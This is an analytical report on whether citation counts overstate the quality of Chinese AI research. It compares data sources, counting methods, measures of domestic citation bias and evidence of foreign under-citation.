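# Whether citation metrics overstate the quality of Chinese AI research

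## What citation counts say about Chinese and American AI research

Citation metrics are statistics based on how often scholarly papers cite earlier ones. Databases add up these citations for single papers, researchers, universities and countries. In artificial intelligence, China now leads the United States on several of these measures. Analysts disagree about whether the lead reflects better research, or mostly more research and a habit of citing other Chinese researchers.

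Researchers cite the work they build on, test or argue with, so a highly cited paper has at least mattered to other specialists. Counting citations also takes far less work than having experts read hundreds of thousands of papers a year. But citations measure attention, and authors also cite a paper to correct it, because everyone else cites it, or because they know the people who wrote it. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, uses citations only as a sign of influence, because the count also depends on the size of the field, national citing habits, language, and the head start that already famous papers have. A careless paper can easily collect more citations than a careful one if more researchers work on its topic.

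### Three measures

Analysts mostly compare countries by three measures. The first is total citations to a country's papers, and the second is citations per paper. The third counts only highly cited papers, usually those in the top 1, 5 or 10 percent by citations for their field and year. Analysts report this third measure either as a share of the country's own papers or as the country's share of all such papers worldwide, and the two are easy to confuse.

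Two invented countries, publishing in the same field and year, show how far the measures can diverge:

| | Northland | Southland |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,000 | 200 |
| Total citations | 8,000 | 2,400 |
| Citations per paper | 8 | 12 |
| Papers in the world's top 10 percent | 90 | 16 |
| Share of own papers in the top 10 percent | 9% | 8% |

Northland has more total citations because it publishes five times as many papers, but Southland has more citations per paper. If a single paper describing software that everyone in the field uses drew 1,500 of Southland's 2,400 citations, Southland's other 199 papers would average about 4.5 each, well below Northland's 8. One highly cited paper is less likely to distort the measure in the bottom row, where Northland is narrowly ahead.

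China once ranked much higher for the number of AI papers it published than for citations per paper. According to Times Higher Education, it published just over 41,000 AI papers between 2011 and 2015, the most of any country, while the United States published almost 25,500. But China ranked 34th on field-weighted citation impact, a version of citations per paper that adjusts for differences between subjects and years.

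### The current figures

Hung uses data published by the OECD from OpenAlex, a broad, open database of papers and citations. In 2025 mainland China produced 35.9 percent of the world's AI papers and the United States 12.0 percent. For citation impact, Hung instead compares shares within a selected group of eleven countries and the European Union, counting France, Germany and Spain both separately and as part of the EU. Within that group, China had about 38 percent of all AI papers in 2025 and about 48 percent of the high-impact ones. The United States had 15 to 16 percent of all papers and 13 to 14 percent of the high-impact ones. China was the only member of the group whose share of high-impact papers was clearly above its share of all papers.

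The threshold for "high-impact" is low here. The OECD's *OpenAlex Methodological note* divides a paper's citations by the number of years between its publication and the coming year, and puts the paper in the top category if the result is above the third quartile, which the note gives as 0.946. A paper scored in the year it appears needs one citation to qualify, and a paper published five years earlier needs six. The OECD calls this category "high quality", a label that Hung drops. Passing a threshold of about one citation a year is weak evidence of who produces the best work, and a few citations from close colleagues are enough to pass it.

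Hung puts citations per paper in 2025 at about 38 for China and about 15 for the United States, with China ahead since around 2019. These figures are hard to take at face value. If papers are grouped by publication year, averages should fall in recent years because newer papers have had less time to collect citations. The American average does fall, from a peak of about 69 in 2001, but the Chinese average rises. An average of 38 for papers at most a year or so old is also surprising when the cut-off for the top quarter is about one citation a year. Database faults or a few papers with enormous counts could explain it. Hung describes the 2025 data as provisional, and this average in particular deserves little weight.

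Another analysis of OpenAlex gives further reason for doubt because it suggests the opposite. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, China accounts for 17.8 percent of AI papers and 20.6 percent of AI citations in 2024, while the United States accounts for 7.3 percent of papers and 12.6 percent of citations. Dividing each country's share of citations by its share of papers gives the average American paper roughly one and a half times the citations of the average Chinese paper. The comparison is rough, since citations in 2024 may go to papers from earlier years, when the American share of output was larger. Still, it suggests that China's lead in total citations is much more certain than any lead in citations per paper.

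Stanford HAI also lists the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year. The United States contributed to 64 of the papers on the 2021 list and China to 33. By 2024 the gap had narrowed to 46 and 41.

Poleg's *U.S. vs. China in Highly Cited AI Research* tracks the top 10 percent of AI articles in OpenAlex and shows China ahead of the United States by 2022, the latest year in the series. American authors appeared on 58 of Stanford's top 100 papers for 2022, and Chinese authors on 34. The two analyses sort AI papers differently, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that China had overtaken the United States in the top 10 percent while still well behind in the top 100.

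Two other widely reported figures come from outside OpenAlex. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) summarises a report by Daniel Hook, chief executive of the research technology company Digital Science, which uses the company's Dimensions database. Hook reports that China received more than 40 percent of global "citation attention" in 2024, and that its output matched that of the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU combined.

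The other figure puts the United States slightly ahead. Yicai's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* (2025) reports that American papers drew 42.9 percent of citations of AI-related papers in top journals in 2024, and Chinese papers 40.2 percent. The numbers come from a white paper, based on Nature Index data, by Fudan University, a Shanghai AI institute and Nature Research Intelligence, which is part of the publisher Springer Nature. The gap was wider in 2020, when the United States had 302,200 such citations and China had 144,800. China Daily (2025), covering the same white paper, gives the 40.2 percent as a share of the global total and omits the restriction to top journals, which makes the number sound much broader than it is.

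### Why the figures disagree

Much of the disagreement starts with what counts as an AI paper. For 2024, Ellis reports about 60,000 AI publications worldwide, Stanford HAI about 258,000, and China Daily 954,500 in journals alone. The largest number is about sixteen times the smallest. Stanford uses an automatic classifier to identify AI papers in English-language computer science. The white paper covers AI across the sciences, so it includes work by chemists and doctors who use AI as a tool. The OECD's rules are relatively strict and count a paper on computer vision or language processing only if OpenAlex also tags it as artificial intelligence or machine learning. Unlike Stanford's count, the corpus behind Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2025), from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, includes papers in Chinese.

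Which country leads can depend on how AI research is defined. *Four Facts About U.S.-China AI Competition in Science* (Trišović, Fogelson and Thompson, 2026) covers only scientific papers whose authors use foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind modern chatbots. China leads in using these models, but the American papers have more scientific impact, even when the models are similar in size.

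Most sciences publish their best work in journals, but much of the best machine learning research goes to conferences, which review and publish full papers. The leading venues ranked in *Position* (2025), a critique of the conference system, are all conferences. They include NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR for machine learning, CVPR for computer vision and ACL for language processing. Stanford HAI counts about 124,000 AI papers in journals in 2024, 62,000 at conferences and 62,500 in repositories, where researchers post preprints before or without formal review.

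A study of journals therefore covers only part of the field, and the Nature Index covers an especially narrow part. Its coverage expanded in June 2026 to 177 journals and one conference, its first (Nature Index, 2026). The 2024 citation shares predate that change, so they include no conference papers. This omission may disadvantage the United States more than China, because American institutions contributed the largest share of papers in *CS-PaperSum* (2025), a dataset drawn from 31 leading computer science conferences. However, that share is based on paper counts and does not show how citations would be divided between the two countries.

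Many AI papers can't be credited to a country because the database doesn't record where their authors work. The *OpenAlex Methodological note* reports that OpenAlex has this information for only about 51 percent of AI publications. In Stanford's 2024 data, the country is unknown for 39.3 percent of papers, nearly four times the difference between the Chinese and American shares. The missing data would have little effect on the rankings if it were spread evenly across countries, but there is no guarantee that it is.

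Analysts can fill in some of the missing country data by looking up authors' profiles. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of AI use in science, did this and raised the share of its papers with a country for the first or last author from 42.6 percent to about 77 percent. But the profiles also contain errors. Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*, found that their own profiles wrongly listed eight past institutions for Borrego and eleven for Urbano. *An analysis of the suitability of OpenAlex for bibliometric analyses* (2024) reports that OpenAlex also indexes fewer references than Scopus, Elsevier's commercial database. Each missing reference lowers the cited paper's citation count.

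How Hong Kong's papers are counted matters less, but it can still change a ranking. OpenAlex gives Hong Kong its own country code, so Hung leaves its papers out of the Chinese total. Stanford HAI also lists Hong Kong separately, with 15 of the top 100 papers of 2024. Some of those 15 presumably have mainland co-authors and already count for China. If at least six do not, China and Hong Kong combined would pass the American total of 46.

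The last difference is in how papers with authors in several countries are counted. Whole counting gives each country full credit, while fractional counting splits one credit among the countries according to the authors' addresses. In the OECD's example, a paper has four authors in the United States, one in China and one in France. Fractional counting gives the three countries 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6 of a paper, and whole counting gives them one paper each. Hung's shares of output are fractional. Stanford's top 100 and Poleg's series use whole counts, which is why Stanford's country totals add up to more than 100.

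The choice of counting method matters here because China and the US collaborate so often, on 12,200 AI papers in 2024 according to Yicai. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* compared matched papers and found that joint work has always had more impact than either country's work without the other. Whole counting credits these higher-impact papers in full to both countries. It may also explain the Nature Index shares of 42.9 and 40.2 percent, which would otherwise leave just 17 percent for the rest of the world.

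### The dispute

Few people doubt that China produces the most AI papers, and by most broad counts it also has the most citations. Critics argue that these citation totals overstate how much the rest of the world values the work, because a high proportion of the citations come from researchers in China. They add that Chinese careers long depended on publication counts, and that businesses known as paper mills sell papers and citations to researchers.

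A country that writes a third of a field's papers also writes about a third of its reference lists, so it will supply a large share of the citations to every country's work, including its own, even if its researchers ignore nationality. Across the sciences, *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) finds a strong preference for domestic work in both China and the United States, and almost no tendency among American researchers to cite Chinese papers. Foreign neglect may therefore lower China's count while domestic citation raises it. In AI, *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026), which covers articles published up to 2021, finds China challenging the United States and the EU for the lead in citations from abroad. The headline shares from Hung, Digital Science, Stanford and the Nature Index all combine domestic and foreign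 citations, so they cannot settle the dispute over domestic citation.

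## How much of China's citation count comes from within China

Most citations to China's highly cited papers come from China. *「科学技術指標 2024」を公表します* (2024), a summary of that year's science indicators from Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy, reports domestic citation shares for papers in the top 10 percent by citations, using fractional counting. For papers from 2020 to 2022, the share was 62 percent for China and 24 percent for the United States. For papers from 2000 to 2002, the shares were 40 and 34 percent.

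Science Japan's *Research paper status of major countries* (2025), a news report on a later survey by the same institute, puts the domestic share of citations in 2021-2023 at 67 percent for China and 23 percent for the US. When the institute sorted individual papers by domestic share, American papers clustered at 20 to 30 percent and Chinese papers at 80 to 90 percent. Two-fifths of China's top-10-percent papers drew at least 80 percent of their citations from within China, so there is a large group of papers that researchers abroad hardly cite, which the average doesn't show.

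These papers made up 23.1 percent of all top-10-percent papers in materials science in 2020-2022, 11.3 percent in computer science and 0.6 percent in space science, according to Murakami and Igami (村上 and 伊神, 2024) in *被引用数Top10％論文の指標としての特性とその位置づけの変化*. NISTEP also ranked papers by American citations alone, which cut China's share of the top 10 percent from 31.8 to 12.3 percent and raised the American share from 17.4 to 48.9 percent. The shift is large, but this ranking is no fairer, since it replaces Chinese home bias with American.

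Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, studied papers in leading journals from 2000 to 2021 and found that 57.2 percent of citations to Chinese papers came from within China, while 37.1 percent of citations to US papers came from within the US. Part of the gap arises because China publishes more papers (26.9 percent of the world's total in 2020-2022, compared with 15.0 percent for the US), but how much is disputed.

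### Subtracting the expected share

Qiu and colleagues took 3.75 million articles from 461 journals in 20 scientific fields, choosing journals in the top tenth of their field on two citation measures. They then collected about 202 million citations to those articles from Web of Science papers, whether or not the citing paper was in a leading journal. Their benchmark assumes that, without bias, each country would supply the same share of citations to everyone's work as its share of the world's papers. Home bias is whatever remains:

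home bias = domestic citation share − share of world publications

China's home bias is 42.3 percentage points (57.2 − 14.9), compared with 15.9 for the US (37.1 − 21.2). India and Iran rank next after China, at 23.2 points each. China has the largest home bias in 18 of the 20 fields.

To correct the rankings, Qiu and colleagues leave foreign citations unchanged and multiply domestic ones by a country's publication share divided by its domestic citation share. For China the factor is 14.9/57.2, or 0.26, so a domestic citation counts about a quarter as much as a foreign one.

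| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Citations received | 16.9 million | 81 million |
| From abroad | 7.23 million | 50.9 million |
| Domestic | 9.67 million | 30.1 million |
| Factor | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Domestic after adjustment | 2.52 million | 17.2 million |
| Adjusted total | 9.75 million | 68.1 million |

After the adjustment, China drops from second place to fourth, behind the United Kingdom and Germany. It already ranked 14th in citations per paper, with 39.7 compared with 71.4 for the top-ranked US, and it falls to 20th, with 23.0.

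These rankings combine two decades of data, which puts China at a disadvantage. Its share of top-journal articles rose from 1.1 percent to 25.8 percent over the period, so many of its papers were only a few years old when the count ended. The adjustment also removes surplus domestic citations without reassigning them, although an unbiased researcher would presumably have cited somebody else instead. The US loses about 13 million citations this way, and none are credited to Chinese papers that American authors may have overlooked.

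A larger question is whether the surplus citations should be discounted. Some are author self-citations, which neither headline share separates from other domestic citations. *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact* (Deng, Ma and Liu, 2026) cites a 2020 study by Khelfaoui and colleagues, which found that researchers still favour domestic work after author self-citations are removed. It also cites Baccini and Petrovich's 2023 comparison of countries on an abnormal rise in Italy under policies that reward citations.

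Author self-citations are hard to remove when many researchers share a name. An appendix to the working-paper version, Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay's *Paper Tiger?* (2024), removes them for 751 leading chemists outside the US, whose CVs the economists had collected individually. China's home bias in that sample is still 37.6 points, compared with 11.4 for Japan, 10.4 for Germany and 7.0 for the UK. Author self-citation therefore can't explain much of the Chinese figure, at least among elite chemists.

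In the same appendix, Qiu and colleagues test whether domestic citations are less relevant than foreign ones. They used a PubMed algorithm that matches papers by their keywords, titles and abstracts, regardless of who wrote them. In Denmark, which has almost no home bias, their estimates imply that a domestic citation was about 8 percentage points more likely than a foreign one to link papers on closely related topics. For China the implied advantage was about 4 points, but it was too small to distinguish from zero when they estimated each country separately.

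They read this as a sign that domestic citations in home-biased countries involve less engagement with the cited work. That is reasonable as a comparison between countries. But they also say in a footnote that domestic citations in those countries are less related than foreign ones, which the Chinese estimates do not support. By this test, the Chinese chemists' domestic citations were about as relevant as their foreign ones, which is hard to reconcile with counting the domestic ones at a quarter of the value.

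Qiu and colleagues borrowed their method from trade economics. China's home bias in exports is among the lowest of the countries they compare, so they suspect that its home bias in citations comes from something in the Chinese research environment, but they do not identify a cause.

### Dividing by the expected share

Deng and colleagues used a much larger set of about 45 million Web of Science papers from 1980 to 2025, with 1.8 billion citation links between them. They calculated the expected domestic share by shuffling the links at random. Suppose a Chinese paper from 2020 cites a Chinese paper from 2015, while an American paper from 2020 cites an American paper from 2015. The shuffle can swap the two links, so each 2020 paper now cites the other country's work. Every paper keeps the same number of references and citations, and the years still match, but nationality no longer affects who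 cites whom. They repeated the shuffle ten times, then divided the observed domestic share by the expected one, so a ratio of 1 means no home bias.

The researchers compared China with the US, India, the UK and Germany. China's observed share of domestic citations was the highest of the five, always above 50 percent and still rising. Its expected share also rose because China was publishing more. The ratio of observed to expected share stayed above 1 but declined, and was comparatively low among the five countries. In the references of Chinese papers, the preference for domestic work also weakened over about fifteen years, while the other countries' ratios held steady. The researchers give the ratios only in charts, so the decline is hard to quantify. They conclude that much of China's apparent home bias comes from the size of its output.

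### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how home bias is calculated. The table shows three measures of it, based on figures from Qiu and colleagues. The last column is explained below.

| | Domestic citation share | Share of world publications | Difference (points) | Ratio | Relative citing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 57.2% | 14.9% | 42.3 | 3.8 | 7.6 |
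| United States | 37.1% | 21.2% | 15.9 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| India | 26.8% | 3.6% | 23.2 | 7.4 | 9.8 |
| Iran | 24.8% | 1.6% | 23.2 | 15.5 | 20 |

Subtracting makes China the outlier. Dividing puts Iran and India well ahead of it, though China's ratio is still about twice the American one.

Both methods are sensitive to a country's size. A domestic share can't exceed 100 percent, so a country that writes a quarter of the world's papers can't have a ratio above 4, while one that writes 2 percent could in principle reach 50. Growth alone can therefore push the ratio down. It tends to push the difference up, at least until a country is very large. Imagine a country whose papers are always five times as likely as foreign papers to cite its work:

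| Share of world publications | 5% | 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic citation share | 20.8% | 62.5% |
| Difference (points) | 15.8 | 37.5 |
| Ratio | 4.2 | 2.5 |

In this hypothetical example, researchers have not changed their citing habits, yet home bias has more than doubled when measured by subtraction and fallen by 40 percent when measured by division. The real studies report the same two trends. Qiu and colleagues find that China's home bias rose steadily from 28.5 points in 2000, while Deng and colleagues find that it shrank. Both can be right about their own measure, and neither trend is good evidence that Chinese researchers have become more or less inclined to cite each other.

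The "relative citing rate" in the earlier table, which is the constant five in this example, compares how often a country's own papers cite its work with how often foreign papers do, allowing for the number of papers on each side. China's own papers are 14.9 percent of the world's total and supply 57.2 percent of the citations to Chinese work, while the other 85.1 percent supply 42.8 percent. Per paper, Chinese authors therefore cite Chinese work 7.6 times as often as foreign authors do. Americans cite American work 2.2 times as often as foreigners do. NISTEP's figures for 2020-2022 give rates of about 4.4 for China and 1.8 for the United States. China's rate is well above the American one in both datasets, but either favouritism at home or neglect by foreign researchers would raise it.

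### Years, fields and authors

Arithmetic alone does not explain why China's ratio is about twice the American one in the table above but comparatively low in Deng and colleagues. One likely reason is that Qiu and colleagues, in their headline result, compare all citations from 2000 to 2021 with China's average publication share for the whole period, 14.9 percent. Most Chinese papers, and most citations to them, date from the later years, when China's share was much larger. Deng and colleagues avoid this problem by matching publication years.

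Replacing 14.9 percent with the 26.9 percent that China reached in 2020-2022 gives a rough upper limit on the error. China's home bias falls from 42.3 to 30.3 points, and its ratio falls from 3.8 to 2.1, close to the American 1.8. Its adjusted total rises from 9.75 million citations to about 11.8 million. Germany has 12.2 million before any adjustment, so the two countries could easily swap third and fourth place.

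Qiu and colleagues partly address this with a regression, a statistical comparison that controls for several factors at once. They compared citations with publication shares within each field and within four periods of five or six years. China's home bias was about 30 points, against 3.4 for the average country. The gap remained after they controlled for distance, language and each country's overall citing pattern by field and period. Pooling the years therefore probably exaggerates China's home bias but does not create it.

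The regression is weaker support for the claim that China's home bias is at least seven times the average country's. It weights more than 180 countries equally, though many publish very little, and records a zero wherever there are no citations. The American figure of 15.9 points is also more than four times that average. Because the regression still measures home bias by subtraction, it can't show whether China stands out after adjusting for size.

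The choice of journals probably doesn't explain the gap between the studies. Deng and colleagues include ordinary journals as well as leading ones, and Qiu and colleagues expect that adding journals in other languages would raise home bias for countries such as China. Science Japan reports domestic shares of 61 percent for China and 29 percent for the US from a 2023 survey. These figures apparently cover papers at every citation level, so China's share is about as high outside the top group as within it.

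The shuffle also ignores fields, so a Chinese engineering paper can exchange references with an American psychology paper. China publishes heavily in a few fields, with more than 40 percent of top-journal articles in materials science, engineering and computer science by 2021. In those fields, an unbiased author would cite far more Chinese work than a shuffle across all of science implies. Correcting for this should lower China's ratio further.

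Deng and colleagues assign each paper entirely to the country of its first author's main institution, while Qiu and colleagues divide it among countries by its authors' addresses. If a Chinese researcher leads a paper with three American co-authors, who later cite it in a paper of their own, the first method records a foreign citation to Chinese work. The second treats most of that citation as Americans citing American work. The two countries collaborate often, so the choice of method could matter, but neither study measures its effect. Both also leave out conference papers.

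### When domestic citation is deserved

Neither benchmark distinguishes favouritism from China's leadership in particular topics. Chinese authors wrote 42.5 percent of top-journal articles in computer science in 2021. Suppose they wrote 70 percent of those on one topic. Even if everyone working on that topic ignored nationality, Chinese papers on it would get 70 percent of their citations from China. Compared with the 42.5 percent benchmark for all of computer science, this would register as 27.5 points of home bias. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that some of the bias they measure may arise this way.

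Research on local subjects also concentrates citations on one country's papers. In ThePrint's *China’s rise in research papers has an unfair ‘home bias’*, the palaeontologist Advait Jukar describes repeatedly citing the same Indian papers when writing about the Siwalik hills, because the research is regional.

Measuring home bias topic by topic would remove this problem but introduce another. If nearly everyone working on a topic is Chinese, a topic-level benchmark will show no home bias, whether they are ahead of the rest of the world or citing one another on a question nobody else finds useful. The domestic citation share can't distinguish these cases, so researchers outside the group would have to judge the work.

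## How far foreign researchers cite Chinese AI papers

The simplest way to correct for domestic citation is to count only citations from abroad. *Comparing U.S. and Chinese Contributions to High-Impact AI Research*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), partly takes this approach to AI papers from 2010 to 2019. In 2010 Chinese researchers published half as many papers in the top 5 percent by citations as American researchers did, and by 2019 they published as many. But only 35 percent of the citations to China's top papers came from outside China. The number from abroad rose steadily, but the United States kept its lead in international citations. CSET attributes this lead to closer American ties with other leading AI producers.

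That leaves 65 percent of citations from within China, close to the 62 percent that Japan's NISTEP found for top-10-percent papers across all sciences. The years and thresholds differ, but AI doesn't look unusual.

Some of the foreign citations went to papers that Chinese researchers wrote with Americans. These joint papers made up 24 percent of each country's highly cited AI papers in 2019. A later update, CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output*, suggests that China has come to depend less on them. In 2021, they made up 28 percent of American papers in the top 10 percent by citations and about 17 percent of Chinese ones. Each joint paper counts toward both countries' totals, so China must have had about 1.6 times as many top-10-percent papers as the United States. The update puts China ahead on this measure from 2016.

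The update also finds that the United States published more top-10-percent papers than China in machine learning and language processing from 2018 to 2022. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which used Web of Science, keyword searches and fractional counting, found that China was ahead in machine learning and the two countries were about level in language processing.

### Why foreign citations are a lopsided measure

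Counting only foreign citations removes home bias but puts large producers at a disadvantage. If nationality played no part in citing and every AI paper drew 100 citations, a Chinese paper would get 64 of them from abroad and an American paper 88, because China writes about 36 percent of the world's AI papers and the United States about 12 percent. The Chinese paper would have 27 percent fewer foreign citations even if the two were equally good. Dividing foreign citations by the number of papers written abroad would fix this.

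*Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) finds that Chinese and US papers each get their largest share of citations from their own country and a sizeable share from the other, but that Chinese papers get a significantly lower proportion from abroad. It suggests that this may be an "audience effect" rather than a sign of lower quality.

Adjusting for size still leaves the question of whether foreign researchers overlook good Chinese papers.

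### Who cites whom at NeurIPS

*One Venue, Two Conferences* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2022) examined citations by NeurIPS papers from 2012 to 2021, sorting papers into Chinese, American and European by their authors' institutions. Its benchmark was each region's share of the dataset, so if Chinese papers make up a third of the dataset, about a third of each region's citations should go to Chinese work.

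| | To Chinese papers | To American papers |
|---|---|---|
| Citations by Chinese papers | 21% | 34% |
| Citations by American papers | 9% | 41% |
| Benchmark (share of dataset) | 34% | 60% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that Chinese and American researchers under-cite each other. American papers cited European work more often than Chinese work, although the dataset contained about six times as many Chinese papers as European ones.

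The benchmark is too high, though. By this standard, even Chinese authors under-cite Chinese papers, which make up 21 percent of their references against a benchmark of 34 percent. The rows don't add up to 100 percent, presumably because many references go to papers from other regions or of unknown origin. The researchers acknowledge that many also go to older papers from outside NeurIPS, which are less likely to be Chinese.

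The dataset also overrepresents Chinese papers. China's share of all NeurIPS papers was 13.6 percent in 2020 and 17.5 percent in 2021, about half or less of its share in the dataset. The researchers cut their sample from 9,460 papers to 1,792. They dropped 43 percent of the original papers because AMiner, a Chinese database, had no record of the authors, which they warn probably favoured Chinese papers. They also removed papers from large corporate labs such as Google and Tencent, and papers with authors in more than one region.

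Comparing the rows with each other does not require the benchmark. For every 100 citations to American work, Chinese papers made about 62 to Chinese work and American papers about 22, so the divide is real within this sample. It is also uneven, because Chinese papers cited American work almost as much as American papers did (34 percent against 41), while American papers cited Chinese work less than half as much as Chinese papers did.

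These numbers can't show which side is responsible for the gap. European authors also cited few Chinese papers, but that doesn't settle the question, because they have close ties to American researchers and may have overlooked the same work.

Different interests explain some of the gap. Zhao and colleagues give the example of tracking people through video, which is widely studied in China but which many North American researchers avoid because of concerns about biometric data. They also mention Deep Forests, a machine learning method from Nanjing University with more than 600 citations, mostly Chinese. PCANet, an image classification method from a lab in Singapore, drew most of its 1,200 citations from China and the rest of East Asia, so the divide doesn't always follow the nationality of the cited authors.

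Research on language processing shows a similar gap. *Geographic Citation Gaps in NLP Research* (2022) reports that researchers in the five countries with the most publications cite very little work from China, India, Italy or Spain. It also finds large regional differences in citations after controlling for publication venue, so publishing in less prominent venues doesn't fully explain them.

### Growing apart from the United States

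The NeurIPS data stop in 2021 and cover only one conference. Deng and colleagues corrected for the size of China's output across all the sciences, but nobody appears to have published a similar analysis of AI alone that includes conference papers and recent years. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* comes closest. It uses about 2 million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021, along with later papers that cite them.

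For each year, the researchers generated 500 random versions of the network of citations between countries. In these versions, each country kept, on average, its total citations given and received and its number of partner countries. The researchers then compared the real number of citations between two countries with the average in the random versions and expressed the gap in standard deviations, a measure of how much the random versions varied.

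China and the United States exchange fewer citations than this model predicts, and the shortfall has grown since 2000. They still exchange more citations than any other pair of countries, and the number has kept rising, but the expected number has risen faster. The result held under two other ways of randomising the network.

Britain and Germany have moved closer to the United States and further from China, in both citations and joint papers. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel have moved closer to both. India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan have moved closer to China and further from the United States. Some of these groupings depend on the method. Australia, for example, moves closer to China alone in the main analysis but closer to both countries in one of the checks.

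This is evidence against the idea that only Chinese researchers are interested in Chinese AI papers. It is weaker evidence on whether Americans neglect them, because the total combines citations in both directions. If Chinese authors cited American papers less and Americans cited Chinese papers as much as before, the total would still fall short. The largest AI producers have also mostly grown apart from one another, as have the largest within Europe, so the Chinese-American split partly reflects a wider pattern.

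### Whether Americans overlook comparable papers

To show that foreign researchers neglect Chinese work, a study has to compare it with equally good work from elsewhere. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), the economists who calculated that China has an unusually large home bias, attempted this comparison for chemistry in *Who stands on the shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?*.

The economists studied chemistry papers from 2000 to 2018, each written by researchers working in a single country. In the raw data, Chinese papers received 48 percent fewer American citations than papers from other countries outside the United States. The gap shrank to 34 percent after the economists adjusted for publication year, since Chinese papers tend to be newer, and to 24 percent when they also compared papers within the same journal.

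They then matched 6,905 Chinese papers by leading chemists with 9,287 from other countries, again excluding the United States. Matched papers had appeared in the same journal and year, and had similar numbers of authors, similarly senior lead researchers and similar citation counts. The economists left American citations out of those counts, since these were what they wanted to explain, and gave domestic citations less weight to correct for home bias. The results changed little when they ignored domestic citations or counted them in full.

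For each paper, Qiu and colleagues used PubMed's automatic matching to list later American articles on closely related topics. This gave 188,753 pairs in which the American article could reasonably have cited the earlier paper, and it did so in 3.2 percent of them. The chance was 0.9 percentage points lower for Chinese papers than for comparable ones, a discount of 28 percent relative to the average. None of the other leading chemistry countries they tested had a significant discount.

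The discount fell by more than half for Chinese chemists who had trained in the United States. There was no clear discount for American authors with Chinese names, or for papers by 40 chemists with Chinese names who worked outside mainland China. Hostility to Chinese people is therefore an unlikely explanation. The economists also found little sign that Americans were avoiding subfields with retracted papers. They think the most likely explanation is that American chemists know less about work done in China because they have fewer contacts there.

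The matched papers may still differ in quality in ways that journals and citation counts don't capture. The estimate also covers only a small share of the 43,979 American articles that cited these papers, because PubMed classed just 14 percent of those articles as closely related. Qiu and colleagues restricted the sample to exclude citations made out of courtesy or to please a referee, but the discount could be larger or smaller among the other 86 percent.

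They also warn against applying the result to fields with different team structures or migration patterns. AI is one such field. Many of its papers are free to read as preprints, and Zhao and colleagues point out that some American labs consist largely of Chinese students. Both should make Chinese work easier for Americans to find. The discount in AI could be well below 28 percent, but nobody seems to have measured it with matched papers.

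### How China can be both under-cited and over-cited

Evidence from the sciences as a whole is consistent with the evidence from chemistry. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* uses 39 million journal articles from 2000 to 2022, excluding self-citations. It estimates how often papers from one city should cite papers from another, given how much each city publishes, the distance between them, the age of the cited work and the cited city's general ability to attract citations. It treats the difference between actual and estimated citations as one country's preference for another. Other countries' preference for Chinese work has improved but remains negative overall, while their preference for American work is strongly positive.

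These controls don't fully separate foreign neglect from Chinese home bias, so home bias could explain some of the apparent under-citation. The model uses all the citations a city receives, including domestic ones, to estimate how well it attracts citations. If Chinese authors cite papers from Beijing unusually often, the model may overestimate Beijing's appeal to foreigners, and their citations will then seem too few.

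A different benchmark gives the opposite result. Qiu and colleagues describe their method as a more detailed version of "citational lensing", which compares the citations between two countries with the similarity of their papers' text. It assumes that countries working on the same subjects should cite each other often. Across nearly 20 million papers from 1980 to 2012, citational lensing shows China as under-cited in the 1980s and early 1990s but over-cited in the 2000s. In engineering and computing, China's score had passed those of some European countries by 2012.

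The findings are compatible because one approach compares individual papers and the other compares countries. Suppose China publishes 10,000 papers that each get two American citations, and Switzerland publishes 500 that each get three. China then has 20,000 American citations and Switzerland has 1,500. If both countries work on similar subjects to Americans, China will look over-cited for its subject matter, even though Americans cite each Chinese paper a third less often than each Swiss one. The number of papers can't fully explain the results, because it accounts for only a modest part of the differences between countries on the text measure. Reputation and quality could also matter, and the text data end before most of the recent growth in AI.

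The comparison of matched papers is more useful for judging quality because it is meant to hold quality constant. It also implies that correcting only for home bias goes too far. The table below starts with 100 citations to highly cited Chinese AI papers, divided in the proportions CSET found. It assumes that China writes a third of the world's papers, so unbiased Chinese authors would supply half as many citations as everyone else combined. The last row also assumes that all foreign researchers under-cite Chinese work by 28 percent.

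| | From China | From abroad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As counted | 65 | 35 | 100 |
| Home bias removed | 17.5 | 35 | 52.5 |
| Foreign neglect corrected as well | 24 | 49 | 73 |

On these assumptions, foreign neglect would offset a good part of the correction for home bias, but not all. The true total could be higher, because some of the domestic surplus reflects topics on which China does most of the research. It could be lower if Americans overlook Chinese AI papers less than they overlook Chinese chemistry papers, or if researchers in other countries don't overlook them at all. American totals would shrink too, though probably by less, since American home bias is smaller.

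### Checks that do not use citations

Conference acceptances don't depend on who cites whom. Reviewers at the leading AI conferences usually judge papers without seeing the authors' names, though they can sometimes guess them from a preprint. CSET found that China's share of papers at 13 top AI conferences grew from 13 percent in 2010 to 31 percent in 2019, while the American share fell from 55 to 51 percent.

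In 2019, China and the United States were level in the top 5 percent of papers by citations, but the United States was still well ahead at the main conferences. We would expect this if citations overstated the quality of Chinese research. But the citation figures also cover journals, and Chinese researchers may have published more of their best work there. The comparison also depends on which conferences are counted. China had 13.6 percent of NeurIPS papers in 2020, less than half its share across CSET's 13 conferences in 2019.

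A country can also raise its share of acceptances by submitting more papers of the same quality, so the share reflects how much good work it produces rather than the average quality of its papers. Acceptance rates would help measure average quality, although they also depend on how selective researchers are about what they submit.

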